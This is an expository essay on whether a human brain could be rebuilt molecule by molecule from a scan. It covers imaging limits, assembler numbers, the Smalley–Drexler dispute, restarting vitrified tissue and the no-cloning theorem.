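Merkle, who did more than anyone to work out how to rebuild a person from a molecular scan, thought emulation might be simpler. A molecular scan has to record far more than a wiring map does. By Merkle's count, a list of a brain's proteins and lipids would take 10²⁵ bits, several hundred times as much data as electron microscope images of the whole brain. Rebuilding the brain also requires turning that list back into matter, a step emulation doesn't need.

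A rebuilt brain also has to be alive as soon as it warms up. An operator can pause an emulation to fix a mistake, but a living brain starts to die within minutes of losing its blood supply, so it needs a body or machines that do a body's work. Simulating a body would add less than a thousandth to the computing load of a spiking brain model, but building one means assembling about fifty times as much tissue as the brain alone.

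### Reading molecules in place

Cryo-electron tomography is the closest thing to a molecular scan today. Technicians freeze a sample so quickly that its water solidifies as a glass, thin it until electrons can pass through, and photograph it from many angles. Software combines the photographs into a three-dimensional image called a tomogram. The method needs no stains or fixatives, so the molecules stay roughly where they were in life.

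*Cryogenic electron tomography by the numbers* (Ansell, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) surveys 227 articles that used the method on cells and tissues. Cryogenic electron tomography routinely shows details of 2 to 4 nanometres, but only in samples less than about half a micrometre thick. For thicker samples, an ion beam usually carves out a slab about 0.18 micrometres thick, called a lamella, which takes an hour or more. A typical tomogram covers a square of the lamella 1.8 micrometres wide, or about 0.6 cubic micrometres of tissue. A human brain would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ tomograms, which would take one microscope 23 billion years at a rate of one every five minutes.

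More microscopes would reduce the time needed, but the ion beam would still destroy the tissue above and below each lamella. Ansell and colleagues calculate that one lamella typically captures 1% of an animal or plant cell. A newer technique cuts a block of tissue into sections about 4 micrometres thick and makes one lamella from each, but this still wastes more than 95% of the tissue. Cutting with a diamond knife leaves no gaps but distorts the slices.

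Glynn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A generalizable and targeted molecular biopsy approach*, used the method on mouse hippocampus. In one synapse-rich layer they recorded 359 sets of images, 56 of which contained a synapse. They could see vesicles about 45 nanometres wide, some of them releasing their contents, and molecules bridging the gap between neurons. They could not always see the postsynaptic density, the patch of receptors and supporting proteins that largely sets a synapse's strength. If each set covered the usual volume, the 359 sets covered about 210 cubic micrometres in total, or 1.5% of the volume of tissue per neuron in a human brain. They also lost about 9% of their sections when moving them between microscopes, which would be a serious problem in reconstructing a particular person's brain.

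It is also much easier to detect a molecule than to identify it. Electrons damage the molecules they pass through, so microscopists have to use a weak beam, and the images are mostly noise. *TomoSwin3D*, which describes software for recognising molecules in tomograms, puts the signal-to-noise ratio below 0.1. Researchers get sharper pictures by averaging thousands of copies of the same molecule. That works well for finding out what a ribosome looks like, but a molecular scan has to identify each individual molecule, and averaging can't do that.

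Large molecules such as ribosomes, which weigh about 3 million atomic mass units (a hydrogen atom weighs about one), can be recognised individually. But in *Region of Interest Segmentation and Morphological Analysis for Membranes in Cryo-Electron Tomography* (2026), individual proteins of 120,000 units were too small and flexible to make out, and the typical protein in Merkle's count weighs only 50,000. Better software may help. *The microscope is the mask* (2026) trains a network on simulated tomograms because the labels on real ones mostly cover large, common proteins. Software can't recover information missing from the images, though, and physics limits the electron dose.

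Atom probe tomography identifies individual atoms. The operator shapes the sample into a needle about 100 nanometres wide at the tip and applies a strong electric field, which pulls atoms off one by one. A detector records where each atom lands and its flight time, which reveals its mass. Metallurgists use the technique on alloys, and biologists have tried it on a few small samples, such as ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The detectors miss at least a fifth of the atoms, and soft tissue tends to come off in fragments that software has to piece back together. At 100 million atoms per needle, a brain would need more than 10¹⁸ needles.

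Scanning probe microscopes, which Merkle would use, can show the bonds inside a single molecule. In 2009 researchers at IBM in Zurich imaged the five rings of pentacene by attaching a single carbon monoxide molecule to the microscope's tip. But pentacene is flat and rigid, and it lay on a clean surface in a vacuum a few degrees above absolute zero. A freshly cut face of frozen brain is rough and contains hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecule, most of them partly buried. Merkle's design also needs a way to remove one layer without disturbing the next.

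### Placing atoms and assembling parts

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, also of IBM, dragged xenon atoms one by one across a nickel surface to spell out the company's name. They worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface through a tiny electric current. By the end of that year, according to the magazine Cryonics (1991), Eigler had found a way to pick an atom up and put it down elsewhere. Merkle's 1994 article in Cryonics quotes Eigler's hope that "someday we'll be able to reassemble me, atom by atom".

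Since then the patterns have become larger. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper. But nobody has built a protein this way, and the structures are still flat, use a few kinds of atom on a carefully prepared surface, and take seconds or minutes per atom to build.

DNA offers a faster way to put molecules in chosen places. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a long strand folds into a designed shape because about 200 short strands each pin two or more parts of it together. Chemists can attach other molecules at points about 6 nanometres apart. The strands drift in warm water until they bind in the right places, so trillions of copies form at once without any machine. By 2017 researchers in Munich had joined such shapes into objects weighing over a billion atomic mass units. The weakness is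 that the DNA sequences determine where each part goes, so each position that has to differ from the others needs its own sequence, and a brain has about 10²¹ proteins to position.

Biologists have also tried to build cells. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome of about a million DNA letters from chemicals and put it into a living cell of a related species, which supplied everything but the genome and then followed the new genome's instructions. Other laboratories enclose purified ribosomes, enzymes and DNA in a lipid bubble, where the mixture makes proteins for some hours. By 2025 nobody had used purified parts to build a cell that could keep growing and dividing.

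Tissue printers deposit living cells in a soft gel, usually to within tens or hundreds of micrometres. In 2019 a team at Tel Aviv University printed a heart the size of a rabbit's, though it could not pump. In 2024 a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison printed layers of human neurons, which grew connections to one another. Such tissue is useful for testing drugs, but the printer controls only where the cells go. A copy of someone's brain tissue would also need the same synapses, which the cells form on their own.

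Merkle suggested one way around that in a 1994 article. Every *C. elegans* worm develops through nearly the same sequence of cell divisions, so growth can be precise in principle. In his scheme, a tiny computer in every human cell would dictate when the cell divided, where it moved and which synapses it formed, and the computers would later wash out of the body. He conceded that this could not place individual molecules.

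### How many machines a brain would need

The assembler Drexler proposed would use computer control to place molecules directly. Merkle estimates that a small one, with six arms and its own memory, would weigh less than a billion atomic mass units, which puts it between a ribosome and a bacterium in mass. By the design figures, its arms would be accurate to 0.1 or 0.2 nanometres despite thermal motion, and each could carry out one operation in about a microsecond.

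Suppose that each device places a million molecules a second, and that the builder has a year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. For a brain of 10²⁵ molecules,

devices = 10²⁵ / (10⁶ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

Three hundred billion devices would weigh about half a milligram and fit side by side on one face of a growing brain. That face has room for a trillion devices at the spacing of Merkle's scanning tips.

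| What the devices place | Molecules | Devices for a one-year job | Weight of the devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's proteins and lipids, with water added in bulk | 2 × 10²³ | 6 × 10⁹ | 0.01 mg |
| A brain, in round figures | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.5 mg |
| A brain, including every water molecule | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2 mg |
| A whole body, at 50 times the round figure | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 26 mg |

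The result hardly changes if the devices are much slower. Merkle's own calculation assumes they take molecules apart and rebuild them at a tenth of the speed of a ribosome, or 100 seconds per protein and one second per lipid. Repairing a brain in about three years would then require 3.2 × 10¹⁵ devices, weighing between 5 and 53 grams in total. A body would need up to 2.7 kilograms of them.

Heat is manageable too. Fahy questioned how anyone would power such machines at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and Alcor's 1991 repair scenario left the question open. Breaking a strong chemical bond takes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If every placement released a hundred times that as heat, 10²⁵ placements over a year would produce about 19 watts, which ten litres of liquid nitrogen a day could carry away. Delivering power to each device is a separate design problem.

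All of this assumes that somebody can make the first assembler. A device of a billion mass units has roughly 80 million atoms if they are mostly carbon. If a microscope operator could build in three dimensions, which nobody can yet, and placed an atom every ten seconds without a mistake, building one device would take 26 years. An assembler working at a million atoms a second could copy itself in 80 seconds, and 38 doublings would produce all 300 billion assemblers in under an hour. These figures are therefore almost no guide to how hard rebuilding is, because nearly all of the difficulty is in getting from today's microscopes to the first working machine, and in finding out whether such a machine can work at all.

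### The dispute over assemblers

The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. He argued in Scientific American in 2001 that a chemical reaction depends on a dozen or so atoms around the site where bonds change. A machine would need a finger to control each one, and there is no room for that many (the "fat fingers" problem). The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom being moved might stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

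In letters that Chemical & Engineering News published in 2003, Drexler replied that the design has no such fingers. The machine would bring one reactive molecule up to another and let them react, much as an enzyme does. He argued that machines of this general kind are possible because ribosomes already build proteins from instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that Drexler had not said what chemistry would replace theirs.

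Merkle's 1994 article had already given one example, from the radicals he also cited against Fahy. Quantum calculations by Charles Musgrave and colleagues suggested that one of these radicals, a short carbon chain called propynyl, could take a chosen hydrogen atom from a molecule with little or no added energy. In theory, this answers Smalley's objection for one reaction. Building an assembler would take thousands of steps, and the tools for each would need similar calculations followed by an experiment.

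The physicist Richard Jones raised a different objection in his 2004 book *Soft Machines*. In water at body temperature, small parts shake constantly and stick to nearly everything. Biology uses these effects, since its floppy molecules fold and find one another by drifting, but a miniature factory robot would have to work against them. Mike Darwin, who ran Alcor's research in the 1980s, makes a similar complaint about other supporters of cryonics in *Decompacting Identity* (2026). He writes that "Cryonics flourishes where data does not exist" and that its supporters tend to picture cells as machines with rigid parts, whereas he compares cells to soap bubbles.

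Working in a cold vacuum avoids much of what Jones described, because parts shake and drift much less, but every molecular machine known to work does so under different conditions. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing, and it called for experiments. That conclusion still seems right, because neither Smalley's objections nor Drexler's calculations settle whether an assembler would work.

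Rebuilding a brain may demand less chemistry than Drexler's original goal of making diamond-like solids. Most molecules in tissue are not bonded to their neighbours, so an assembler could set down lipids and proteins made in bulk by ordinary chemistry, which Merkle compares to stacking bricks. The exception is proteins bonded to the cell's skeleton. A slightly misplaced protein would settle into position on warming, since biological molecules tend to assemble themselves.

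### Getting the copy to start

In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond imagined reassembling Julius Caesar from atoms, each in its own place and moving with its own velocity. A reader of the website Ask a Philosopher objected that a snapshot records positions but not motion, and asked how the copy could be anything but a corpse. Craig Skinner agreed that this was a problem and added that the half-built body would collapse. He suspected that the only way to make a human is to grow one from a cell.

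Motion is the easier problem, because a builder doesn't need to record how each molecule was moving. A water molecule at body temperature travels at about 650 metres a second, but it bumps into its neighbours so often that it loses its original direction within about a trillionth of a second. The overall distribution of molecular speeds depends only on the temperature, so warming the copy supplies the right kind of motion.

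Building at liquid nitrogen temperature also solves the heap problem, because a body that cold is solid. Merkle also described building in liquid water, with a scaffold to hold the membranes in place. In a stricter version, a tether would hold each large molecule until the work was done, and an enzyme would then cut it.

Ions need more care, because the builder has to put them on the correct sides of the membrane and balance their charges very closely. Best explains in *Ischemia and Reperfusion Injury in Cryonics* that neurons use most of their energy to pump ions across their membranes. The pumping keeps potassium high inside the cell and sodium high outside, and spikes depend on that difference. A cell body 20 micrometres wide contains about 350 billion potassium ions, but an imbalance of only 5 or 6 million charges produces its resting voltage. An excess of two ions in every 10,000 would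 produce nearly a volt, which could puncture the membrane. Software could check the balance in the database before building began.

The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Without fresh oxygen and sugar, a brain uses up most of its ATP within a few minutes. The builder can start with a full supply, but the heart and lungs, or a machine, must begin delivering oxygen and sugar almost at once. Brain cells can tolerate some delay, though. In 2019 researchers at Yale circulated a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours, and many of the cells resumed metabolism, although the brains showed no organised activity.

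Merkle's plan would use heating elements built into the tissue to warm a rebuilt brain in microseconds, faster than ice can form. Heating 1.4 kilograms of tissue from −196 °C to body temperature takes nearly a million joules. Delivering that in one microsecond would need about a terawatt, a large fraction of the world's electricity supply. Warming at 80 °C a second would be far more practical, needing about 300 kilowatts for three seconds, and there is now evidence that brain tissue can survive warming at that rate.

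### Reviving vitrified tissue

That evidence comes from German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. They soaked slices of mouse hippocampus, about a third of a millimetre thick, in increasing concentrations of antifreeze until it made up 59% of the solution. They cooled the slices on a copper cylinder chilled to −196 °C. The tissue set as glass, which stopped its molecules from moving. Ten minutes to a week later, they rewarmed the slices at about 80 °C a second and washed the antifreeze out.

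The neurons started working again. Those in one region had a resting voltage of −74.8 millivolts, compared with −74.7 in fresh slices, so their ion gradients had recovered. They received spontaneous signals from other neurons at the normal rate. Their synapses could still strengthen in response to rapid stimulation, by 38% versus 58% in fresh slices, though the difference just missed statistical significance with seven or eight slices in each group. Oxygen use fell by about a quarter, mostly because of the antifreeze, since it fell almost as much in slices that had the antifreeze but were never cooled below −10 °C.

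Whole brains were much harder to preserve. The blood–brain barrier lets water out faster than it lets antifreeze in, so the first brains shrank to less than half their normal weight and did not respond. Alternating between full-strength antifreeze and a weak solution kept later brains at about 70% of their normal weight. The team stored them inside the skull for up to eight days, rewarmed them and cut slices from the hippocampus. Only one attempt in three gave usable slices, and the team left the failures out of its measurements, so the results show the best case. The slices last only 10 to 15 hours.

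In *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep*, a May 2026 Nautilus interview, one of the researchers stressed that they had recovered slices and had not brought any animal's brain back to consciousness. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) reports similar success with organoids, small balls of human brain tissue grown in a dish. After rewarming, they were about as active as organoids that had never been cooled, and early results suggest they can be stored for over a year.

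Work on other organs is further ahead, and researchers have vitrified and rewarmed rat hearts, livers and kidneys. In 2023 a University of Minnesota team stored rat kidneys for up to 100 days, then warmed them evenly by filling their blood vessels with iron particles and applying a magnetic field. The team transplanted the kidneys into rats that had no other kidney, and the rats survived. Uniform warming matters more in larger tissue, because the time heat takes to reach the centre grows with the square of the thickness. A human brain is roughly 300 times as thick as one of the mouse slices, so heating it from the outside would take about 90,000 times as long.

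No complex animal has been revived from such temperatures, Song and Dever note. They explain that success with cells doesn't carry over to organs because ice can tear the connections between cells, so a thawed kidney can fail even when nearly all of its cells are alive. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, predicts that researchers will achieve good structural preservation of whole brains well before they can keep the cells alive.

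These experiments are the best available test of the last step of rebuilding. They show that adult brain tissue can restart from a state in which nothing moves, which studies of cooled surgical patients could not show. A builder would have one advantage over German and colleagues, because an assembler could put antifreeze exactly where the tissue needed it without forcing it through the blood vessels. Removing the antifreeze would be just as difficult as it was in the experiments, where careless washing made some of the mouse brains swell until they were unusable.

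### Exact copies and quantum states

Some people suspect that quantum physics forbids copying a person at all. The no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved in 1982, says that no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies a particle in state |0⟩ to give |00⟩, and one in state |1⟩ to give |11⟩. A particle can also be in a mixture called a superposition, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum processes act on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine must produce

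a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two real copies of the particle would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two results match only if a or b is zero, meaning the particle did not start in a superposition. The machine therefore works only on the states it was designed for.

The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying a book or recording that a certain protein sits at a certain point in a membrane. It would matter only if a person's memories or character depended on delicate superpositions, which Tegmark's calculation of how fast such states vanish in neurons makes unlikely. Merkle adds that the arrangement of an atom's electrons usually follows from the atom's type and neighbours. Magnetic states don't seem to matter either, since people come out of strong MRI scanners unchanged.

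The uncertainty principle, which Skinner mentions, is equally harmless. Locating a carbon atom to within 0.01 nanometres leaves its velocity uncertain by at least 260 metres a second, but random thermal motion already makes that velocity vary by about 460 metres a second.

Penrose and Hameroff's proposal about microtubules, described earlier, implies that the brain's exact quantum states matter. A fact that Darwin mentions counts against this. Most microtubules fall apart within minutes when cells cool to between 0 and 5 °C, yet dogs have recovered fully after four or five hours at such temperatures. This isn't conclusive, because some microtubules in neurons resist cold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also explored whether a copy accurate enough to predict someone's choices might conflict with the no-cloning theorem. If exact quantum states did matter, an emulation built from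 a scan would fail just as surely as a rebuilt brain.

### If assembly came first

German and colleagues got neurons to fire again without a model of how those neurons compute. That supports the main argument for rebuilding, that the builder doesn't need to work out how structure produces function.

That advantage matters little while nobody can make an assembler. It would matter a great deal if assemblers arrived before neuroscientists learned to predict a neuron's behaviour from a scan. Assemblers would also help emulation, because someone could use them to make Merkle's tiny impulse loggers, but researchers would still have to turn the recordings into working rules.

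The first test could use the worm *C. elegans*. An adult weighs a few millionths of a gram and has around 10¹⁷ molecules, so a few thousand devices, each placing a million molecules a second, could build one in a year. Researchers could train a worm to avoid a taste, vitrify it, scan it and build the copy. A molecular scan would include the positions of the insulin receptors, which Hendricks thinks such a memory may depend on. The researchers could then warm the copy and test whether it avoids the taste.
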